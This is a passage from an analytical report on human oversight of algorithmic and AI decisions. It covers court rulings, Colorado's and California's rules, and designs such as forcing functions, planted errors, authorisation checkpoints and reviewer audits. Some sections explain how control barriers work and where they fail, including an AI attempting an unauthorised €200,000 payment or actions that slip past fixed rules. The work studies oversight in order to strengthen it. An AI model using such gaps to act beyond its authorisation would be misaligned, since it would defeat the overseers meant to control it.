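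The 2020 *Bridges* ruling on facial recognition gives this argument some support. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it never checked, directly or through someone independent, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret, but that didn't excuse the force. But the ruling rests on a specific duty under equality law and does not establish a general duty to investigate every algorithm. Courts also give officials a lot of room to decide how much inquiry is reasonable.

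If the argument succeeds, it would address a weakness in the other tests. A benefits official can read a whole file and have full authority to depart from the score, yet not know that the score is unreliable for people who have recently moved house. She would be meaningfully involved but badly informed about the system that produces the score. The agency can also check that system once for all its officials.

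### Two American cases

American courts have faced the same problem under different laws. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, rated him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that relying on a formula he couldn't examine violated his right to due process.

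Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must carry warnings, for example that the scores are based on data about groups. Loomis's judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted this.

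No one can check such a statement without rerunning the sentencing. The judge may well have been right, since the case involved a drive-by shooting and Loomis had a criminal record. But a requirement to list independent reasons is weak protection against influence, because people can sincerely present the adviser's reasons as their own, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the company that supplies the advice. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that it only provides software and that its customers decide whom to hire.

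In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco allowed the main claims against Workday to proceed. American law lets people sue an employer's "agent" if the employer has delegated some of its traditional functions to that agent, such as rejecting candidates. According to the complaint, Workday's software recommended some applicants and rejected others, so it took part in the decision rather than only applying the employer's criteria. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet, whose maker isn't responsible for how an employer sorts names in it.

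In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But under Lin's approach, a recruiter's final approval would not automatically protect the vendor, because more than one party can take part in a decision.

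### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has written the most detailed rules on influence. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which replaces a 2024 law that never took effect, covers software used to "materially influence" important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. To meet that standard, the software's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and affect the outcome. The act expressly protects job applicants.

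*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's act with California's new rules, which also take effect on January 1, 2027. California's rules apply only if a business uses a system's output to decide without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado's act can apply even when a reviewer meets all these conditions, because it also covers software that only guides or assists a decision.

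In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a minimal factor. The stricter one required the factor to be trivial or incidental, while the looser one required only that other information play a significantly larger role. Suppose a hiring manager gives a software score a fifth of the weight and interviews the rest. The act would cover the score under the stricter definition because it is more than trivial, but perhaps not under the looser one, because the interviews matter much more. The October draft used the looser definition.

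Both August versions also included a presumption that a score or recommendation was a material influence if the decision-maker had seen it and it matched the outcome, unless the employer showed otherwise. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, that this confused correlation with causation. Crenshaw also argued that the rule would penalise accuracy, because the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently agreed with an accurate tool.

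The bail trial in Dane County gives this objection some support. Most of the judge's decisions that matched the recommendation would probably have matched it anyway, so presuming that the advice influenced them all would have been wrong far more often than right.

Colorado's attorney general adopted the final wording of the rules on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. An output about a person, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, is now presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the employer reviews it before or during that decision. The output no longer has to match the outcome. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores.

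The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and
- had the authority and expertise for that review.

A decision that went against the output also counts in the employer's favour. The manager in the example could probably rebut the presumption with a record of the interviews and work samples, but a manager who hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else could not.

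If the presumption stands, the employer takes on certain duties, but it has not been found to have discriminated. It must explain the software's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days, and the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider. The employer has to confirm that request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without help from AI. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, the reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the output's limits. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The act requires this only where it is commercially reasonable, so employers with many thousands of applicants could argue that it is not reasonable for them.

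Colorado can tolerate more wrong presumptions than a criminal court could, because they mostly lead to notices and a second review. The Chamber would answer that these reviews are expensive in large numbers, and it complained that the department had published no estimate of the cost.

For now the rules cannot be enforced. In April 2026 the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended enforcement of the earlier law and any replacement until 14 days after it rules on a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block the law. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file that request. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the US Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and employers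 generally get 60 days to fix a violation.

### One shortlist under each test

Suppose 300 people apply to manage a shop. Software scores and ranks them, and a recruiter who is free to choose anyone invites 20 to interview, 19 of them from the software's top 20. An applicant ranked 140th is rejected. The recruiter could have produced this same shortlist without ever opening that applicant's file, or after spending two minutes on each of the 300 files, about ten hours in all, with the scores on her screen.

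| Test | She opened only the top files | She read every file with the scores showing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Very probably an automated decision | Depends on how strongly she drew on the scores |
| AI Act Article 14 (from December 2027) | A breach if poor design, training or lack of time prevented real oversight | Probably satisfied if she understands the software's limits |
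| UK law | No meaningful involvement, so the applicant gets the safeguards | Probably meaningful if she weighed the scores against the files |
| California | Covered, because no human was involved in the rejection | Not covered if she can interpret the scores and change the result |
| Colorado | Presumed influence, with nothing to rebut it | Presumed influence, which a record of her reading could rebut |
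| *Mobley* | The vendor may face a discrimination claim | The same |
| *Loomis*, borrowed from sentencing | Fails, because she has no independent reasons | Passes if she can give reasons from the file |

The phrase "almost all", which decided the SCHUFA case, is a poor guide here. The recruiter rejected 279 of the 280 applicants outside the top 20, but with only 20 interviews for 300 people, she would have rejected about 93% of them by choosing at random. Her shortlist is more informative because it included 19 of the top 20, while a random draw would have included one or two on average. Even that doesn't prove she relied on the software, because if the ranking was good, a careful reader might have chosen the same people.

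Most of the tests therefore depend on facts that the applicant can't see. The rejection letter would look the same whether or not anyone had opened the file, and only the employer's records could show which happened. The *Mobley* test avoids this problem because it depends on what the employer delegated to the software, but the applicant must then prove discrimination, which requires data on many other applicants.

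The table also shows that California's rules and Article 22 create an awkward incentive, because an employer can avoid them by adding a sufficiently involved person to the decision. Applicants then lose the protections for automated decisions. In return, they get a real reviewer if that person does the job well, but nothing if the employer has merely convinced a regulator that she does.

### Whether oversight rules protect the people affected

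Ben Green made that problem central to a broader criticism of such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and found that they relied on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, requiring human oversight does more harm than having no such rule, because it reassures the public and lets agencies adopt systems they couldn't otherwise justify. Green called this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid responsibility for the harm.

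*Loomis* fits the criticism quite well. The court had doubts about a secret formula but allowed its use partly because a judge would have the final say. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) apply Green's argument to terms like "human in the loop", which they think let companies present a product favourably without saying what the person does. They also note that the GDPR's protections for solely automated decisions no longer apply once a human takes part, although those affected may know just as little about how the decision was made.

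The field studies don't support the strongest version of Green's claim, since the child-protection workers in Pennsylvania and Colorado seem to have exercised real judgement over their scores. But oversight works in some places and fails in others, so a law that assumes it works is badly designed. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before it started. Article 14 would come closer to this if regulators asked for evidence of how often overseers catch errors, and not only for training records and override buttons.

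In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human operator, who often had little control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian in time, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking for whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, but her job was to watch for hours in case a machine failed, a task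 that Bainbridge had described in 1983 as one people do badly.

The newer laws avoid part of this problem by placing duties on organisations. Colorado's act applies to the employer, *Mobley* may make the vendor liable too, and the AI Act divides responsibility between developers and users. None of them stops an employer from blaming its recruiter internally. The records that rebut a presumption in Colorado could make this easier, since they identify who reviewed the file and for how long.

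Still, there is a good case for presumptions and records. Missing records help an employer if a rejected applicant has to prove that nobody read her file, but hurt the employer under a presumption. That gives managers a reason to allow reviewers the time that Cigna's doctors lacked. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't recall anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate, and companies tracked only how fast recruiters worked.

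Records also help the people affected, if they can see them. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill's comment on the Colorado rules, argues that people need reasons specific to their case and records of what the reviewer actually considered. The German couple could have pointed to the severance payment only if someone had told them that the bank counted the man as having no income. The American privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations also pressed Colorado for stronger rules.

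A record of review can still be weak evidence that someone carefully reviewed the advice. Recruiters can tick a box marked "independent review" as quickly as they can approve a ranking, and a language model can write a plausible justification for each rejection. Time logs are harder to fake, but they can't show what the reader was thinking.

The stricter of Colorado's two August definitions included a better kind of evidence, a judgement the reviewer recorded before the AI output was available. The final rules focus on whether the reviewer examined other information, which someone can do while still relying heavily on the score. An employer could nevertheless have its recruiter note a provisional yes or no on each file before the software shows its ranking. If she wrote "yes" beside the applicant in 140th place and changed it after seeing the score, the employer, the applicant and a court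 would all know that the score had changed her answer.

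## Measures meant to keep the decision with people, and how well they work

A recruiter who writes down her own answer before she sees a ranking is using a *cognitive forcing function*, a design that interrupts people before they quickly accept a recommendation and makes them think when deciding. Organisations can also change reviewers' workloads, the steps between a recommendation and an action, and what they record afterwards. Researchers have tested some of these measures in experiments, but many are still proposals.

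### Changing what the reviewer sees, and when

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. One group had to choose before seeing the suggestion, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only after clicking a button.

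Overall, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They didn't eliminate it, and people liked the most effective designs least. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. Banks should be concerned that a forced pause may be least helpful to the officers who need it most.

A 30-second wait on each file adds half an hour to a queue of 60. Requiring the officer to answer before seeing the AI's advice takes much longer, because the officer has to work out every case unaided, so the bank loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

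Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews evidence that forcing designs work more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions, but it also cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Instructions to think differently have also had mixed results. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* reports an experiment on police investigations with 293 participants, in which telling people to try to disprove their own beliefs did not make them more accurate in judging an innocent suspect's guilt. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one study in which a checklist improved medical students' diagnoses and another in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

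Answering before seeing the agent's recommendation also doesn't stop people from changing their minds for bad reasons. In the trial where a coin flip decided which side the agent took, most analysts who had already taken a position gave it up when the agent disagreed. But a note of their original position at least shows that they switched. *Everything but the Software* (2026) proposes recording the alternatives and the person's reasons before they accept an agent's recommendation, but it did not test this.

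Herdağdelen and colleagues, who ran that trial, suggest that agents ask for the expert's view first or make the best case for every option. They also want agents to point out each decision as it comes up, according to Cornelißen, and want teams to agree which decisions need independent judgement and set aside time for them. Nobody has rerun the trial with an agent that argues both sides, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Arguing both sides would roughly double the reading, and the agent would still choose which options to present.

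Turner proposes putting similar instructions in the file that a coding agent reads at the start of a project, and wants analysts to know how their conclusions would change with other choices of method. For the farming cooperative, four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses. An agent could run all 16 and tell the board how many support extending the advisory service. If 15 do, the analyst's deference hardly matters. If eight do, the board knows that the recommendation depends on choices of method and can ask who made them.

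A second AI opinion is a weaker substitute. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people switched to the AIs' answer more readily when two of them agreed. This improved accuracy overall but lowered it when both AIs were wrong.

Another approach is to show people the evidence without a recommendation. Its best support comes from the Kentucky bail study. Adding evidence to a recommendation is less promising. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a study of 457 American clinicians whose diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a biased AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

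Explanations seem to help when they make checking an answer easier than solving the problem. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when this was true. A loan officer can check a highlighted line on a payslip in seconds, but checking a two-page argument for refusal may take as long as assessing the applicant from scratch.

### Keeping the person and the AI apart

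The strictest way to protect a reviewer's judgement is never to show her the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* tests a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise a second person, who has also worked without the AI's advice, breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this by recombining more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. The method beat ordinary AI advice in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed the second person in 22–49% of cases, and the first person had to judge every case unaided.

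When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice. It was still more accurate overall because it was about ten points more accurate when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, probably because people and the AI found many of the same cases hard. But people who had already reached the right answer before seeing wrong advice kept their answer 80% of the time. An organisation that mainly wants to prevent rare disasters might therefore do better with ordinary advice, even though it influences the reviewer.

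The method also has a limit that depends on how good the people are. If all three judgements are independent, it is a majority vote, which beats the AI alone only when

$$\frac{p_H}{1-p_H} > \sqrt{\frac{p_{AI}}{1-p_{AI}}},$$

where $p_H$ and $p_{AI}$ are the chances that each person and the AI are right. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the people must be right more than 75% of the time. With one that is right 99% of the time, they need about 91%.

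### Changing the reviewer's work

Even a well-designed display helps little if the person checking the AI has no time to read it. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to focus on borderline grades.

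The problem gets worse as AI produces more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

A limit on case load has to be based on how long a proper review takes. If a review takes ten minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, she can handle 36 files a day. A lender with 3,600 files a day would need 100 reviewers. With only ten, it can either let a queue build up or decide openly that 90% of files will go through without review, which is at least honest. Without a limit, the same ten people would have one minute per file, and the lender could still claim that a person had reviewed every loan.

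Asking for fewer, larger approvals also saves reviewers' attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent might finish a whole piece of work and then show all its changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they relate. Claude Code users already reject far more plans than single actions. But a reviewer can more easily miss a bad step among 50 good ones and approve it with the rest. Batching is therefore better suited to work that people can undo than to a list of payments, for example.

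Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions, which makes this advice plausible, but the study didn't test whether a break would have restored their attention. Rotation has a drawback if the new reviewer knows less about the cases.

Regular practice without AI is meant to prevent the loss of skill that the Polish colonoscopy study may have found. Suppose a file takes 30 minutes unaided and ten with AI. Doing one file in 20 unaided raises the average time by 10%, from ten minutes to 11. It also lets the bank compare each officer's unaided answers with the AI's and notice if her judgement gets worse. One file in 20 may or may not be enough to maintain skill, and the answer probably differs between reading X-rays and assessing loans.

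### Planting errors to measure attention

Airports have long used software called threat image projection to test whether the people who review X-ray images of bags are paying attention. It adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the software reveals that the threat was fake, and if not, it shows what they missed. This lets the airport measure how often screeners catch the fake threats without waiting for real ones.

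Screeners need such tests because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Planting errors makes errors less rare, so it may improve attention as well as measure it, though the improvement could disappear when the planting stops.

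*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

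Errors were common in that experiment, so rarity can't explain why the radiologists missed them. The result also suggests that an organisation can catch more errors by choosing its reviewers well, though even the best group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with bad advice.

Planted errors have to look like real ones. If every planted loan error is a misplaced decimal point, officers will learn to look for decimal points. The organisation also has to keep planted errors from taking effect, for example by using old files whose outcome it already knows. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could use to punish people. Reviewers who fear punishment may reject anything suspicious, and the catch rate doesn't count the good recommendations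 they turn down.

### A barrier between proposing and acting

All of these measures rely on the reviewer, but others restrict what an AI system can do by itself. TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* argues that many business systems now retrieve information, choose an action and carry it out in one continuous process, with no point where anyone can check the choice. It recommends turning each choice into a separate record that must pass the company's rules before the system can act on it.

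*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes a design in which one component proposes an action, another decides whether the rules allow it, and a third issues an authorisation. A checkpoint then verifies the authorisation before the target system acts.

At a bank, the AI might propose a €20,000 loan to the couple with the severance payment. The deciding component checks that the amount is within the bank's limits and that a loan officer has signed. The bank then issues an authorisation for that amount and account, and the payment program won't pay without it. If the AI tried to send €200,000 instead, the request wouldn't match the authorisation, so the program wouldn't pay.

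Goujon's design guarantees that every action the checkpoint lets through carries a verified authorisation. The guarantee holds only if every route to action has a working checkpoint, nobody has stolen the keys that sign authorisations, and the action carried out is exactly the one the checkpoint verified. Goujon reports no empirical results and labels the book's performance figures as targets.

Such a barrier can stop the AI from acting without approval, but it can't ensure that the approval is sound. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 loan recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and the officer notices three of the 30. The other 27 are validly signed and authorised, so the payment program pays them out as designed. The barrier treats a signature the same way whether the officer read the file for half an hour or clicked after a second. A barrier that required a signature would have let all of Cigna's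 denials through.

Fixed rules can limit what gets approved, as well as check for a signature. A bank could refuse any loan above a set share of income or require two signatures on large ones, and a computer can apply such rules almost instantly, every time. But rules cover only what the people who wrote them foresaw. A limit of €10,000 per payment doesn't stop ten payments of €9,000 unless another rule limits the total. TechTarget likewise describes systems in which each step is permitted but the sequence leads to the wrong result. Strict rules also block good exceptions. A rule against lending to anyone with no current income would have refused the man with the severance payment, even if an officer had seen that the money would last until his pension started.

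### Giving authority by degrees

An organisation doesn't have to choose between ignoring an AI and obeying it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, combines the AI's recommendation with one from an established, independently validated process:

$$u^{\text{Exec}} = \alpha\,u^{\text{AI}} + (1-\alpha)\,u^{\text{Ref}}.$$

If the AI recommends putting 40% of a fund into shares, the reference process recommends 60%, and the weight on the AI's recommendation, $\alpha$, is 0.25, the fund puts in 55%. The weight rises as evidence of the AI's reliability builds up and falls when that evidence gets worse. The AI's own statements of confidence don't count as proof of reliability.

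In simulations, this policy did best when the AI was fragile, improving or consistently good. When the AI was consistently poor, a simpler rule that quickly moved back towards the reference process did better. Dixon also tested the policy on historical market data, but not in a working organisation. Markets suit it well because share prices give quick feedback and a fund can choose an amount between two others. A court must either release a defendant or not, so it could at most let the AI decide some kinds of case.

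The policy also needs a lot of evidence. If reviewers examine $n$ independent cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that an AI errs in fewer than 1% of cases, an organisation therefore needs about 300 cases with no errors found, assuming that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only one in five, the true error rate could still be 5% after 300 such cases, and the organisation needs about 1,500 to show that it is below 1%. Inattentive reviewers therefore let errors through and also make the AI look ready for more authority than its accuracy justifies.

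### Auditing the reviewer

The organisation therefore needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. Suppose a bank plants 200 wrong recommendations among 10,000 files and its officers catch 40. The catch rate is 20%, and its approximate 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.055.$$

The true rate at which officers catch errors is therefore probably between about 14% and 26%. If the AI also makes 300 real errors in those files that are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the officers will miss roughly 240.

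Halving the margin takes four times as many planted errors. The margin is also much wider for individual officers. If ten officers each received 20 planted errors, an officer who caught four would have a margin of more than 17 points, far too wide for ranking her against her colleagues. The bank's overall margin is also wider than the formula gives if officers differ a lot in skill or many planted errors resemble each other.

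Reviewing the planted errors takes about 33 hours at ten minutes per file, plus the time to write them. The audit should also count how many good recommendations the officers reject. If they reject 1% of the 9,500 good real recommendations, they turn down 95 of them while catching about 60 of the 300 bad ones. If every mistake counts equally, the bank would have made fewer mistakes without the officers' review.

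An override log is easy to keep, but it has the same weaknesses as the override rate. It is more useful if it also records how long each review takes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that take no longer when the case is complicated. Colorado's presumption gives employers another reason to keep such records. But reviewers who know that managers measure their time can leave a file open while they do something else. Requiring reasons only when reviewers disagree also discourages disagreement. The bank could avoid this by asking for reasons on a random sample of files, whichever way the officer decided.

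In a sampled audit, a second person re-examines some finished cases, preferably without seeing the AI's advice or the first decision. Reviewing 2% of 10,000 files at half an hour each would take 100 hours. Unlike planted errors, an audit can uncover kinds of mistake that nobody thought of. But it depends on the second person's skill, and if both people rely on the same incomplete form, both may miss the severance payment.

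None of these records shows how much the advice influences officers' decisions. To measure that, the bank has to vary the advice at random, as Herdağdelen and colleagues did with their coin flips. It could take 1,000 applicants so close to the cut-off that either recommendation is defensible, and show the officer "approve" for a random half and "refuse" for the rest. If officers approve 70% of applicants marked "approve" and 45% of those marked "refuse", changing the advice from "refuse" to "approve" raises the approval rate by 25 percentage points, give or take six. Repeating the test every year would show whether the influence is growing.

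The test takes officers no extra time, but real applicants would get a loan or a refusal partly by chance. A bank could instead choose at random between two models of similar accuracy, as the American university did. Officers who know that some advice is random may trust all of it less, so the test could reduce the influence it is meant to measure. The test also can't show whether that influence is harmful, because an officer who follows good advice on close cases may be doing her job well.

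### When the machine is the better checker

The bank's officers would spend about 1,670 hours reviewing the 10,000 real and planted files to catch some 60 real errors, or about 28 hours per error. That might be worth it if each error meant bombing the wrong house, but probably not if it meant a slightly mispriced loan. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out an objection to human review in medicine, which is that doctors often reject correct AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions and accept wrong ones that fit what they already believe. Critics conclude that where AI consistently does better than people, adding a human reviewer makes diagnosis less accurate.

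This is a strong argument about catching errors. Anthropic's human testers, for example, would have added almost nothing to its classifier. The Colorado social workers are a counterexample, but they had information about each new allegation that their tool lacked. Without such an advantage, a person who rechecks every case after a better checker can add little except mistakes and delay. An organisation could better use those hours on the cases where the machine's output is uncertain.

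The usual reply is that organisations keep people involved for more than catching errors. *Beyond AI advice* points out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be legally and ethically accountable. Faas and colleagues add that oversight preserves human judgement in decisions that affect people's lives. Some of those decisions have no correct answer. For example, a more accurate prediction of reoffending doesn't settle how much a defendant's youth should count in their favour.

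Accountability is a weaker reason to have someone approve every case. It is unfair to blame an officer for a decision she had ten seconds to make, and she can't explain it to the applicant. The manager who set her caseload and chose the cut-off score is a better person to hold responsible, and can answer for thousands of cases without signing each one. Applicants who appeal would still need someone with the time and power to reopen their case.

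The argument from values is stronger, but it gives people the decisions in which their role is hardest to check with the available tests. Whether a cooperative should judge farms by yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost depends partly on what it wants from the farms. People should make decisions like that, but in the analysts' trial the agent settled most of them. Planted errors can't measure whether people attend to such choices, because neither option is an error. A bank can plant 200 mistakes to find out whether its officers notice a wrong income figure. To find out whether its directors really chose the lending policy they signed, it would have to vary the advice they received, and a board that sets policy once a year makes too few decisions for that.
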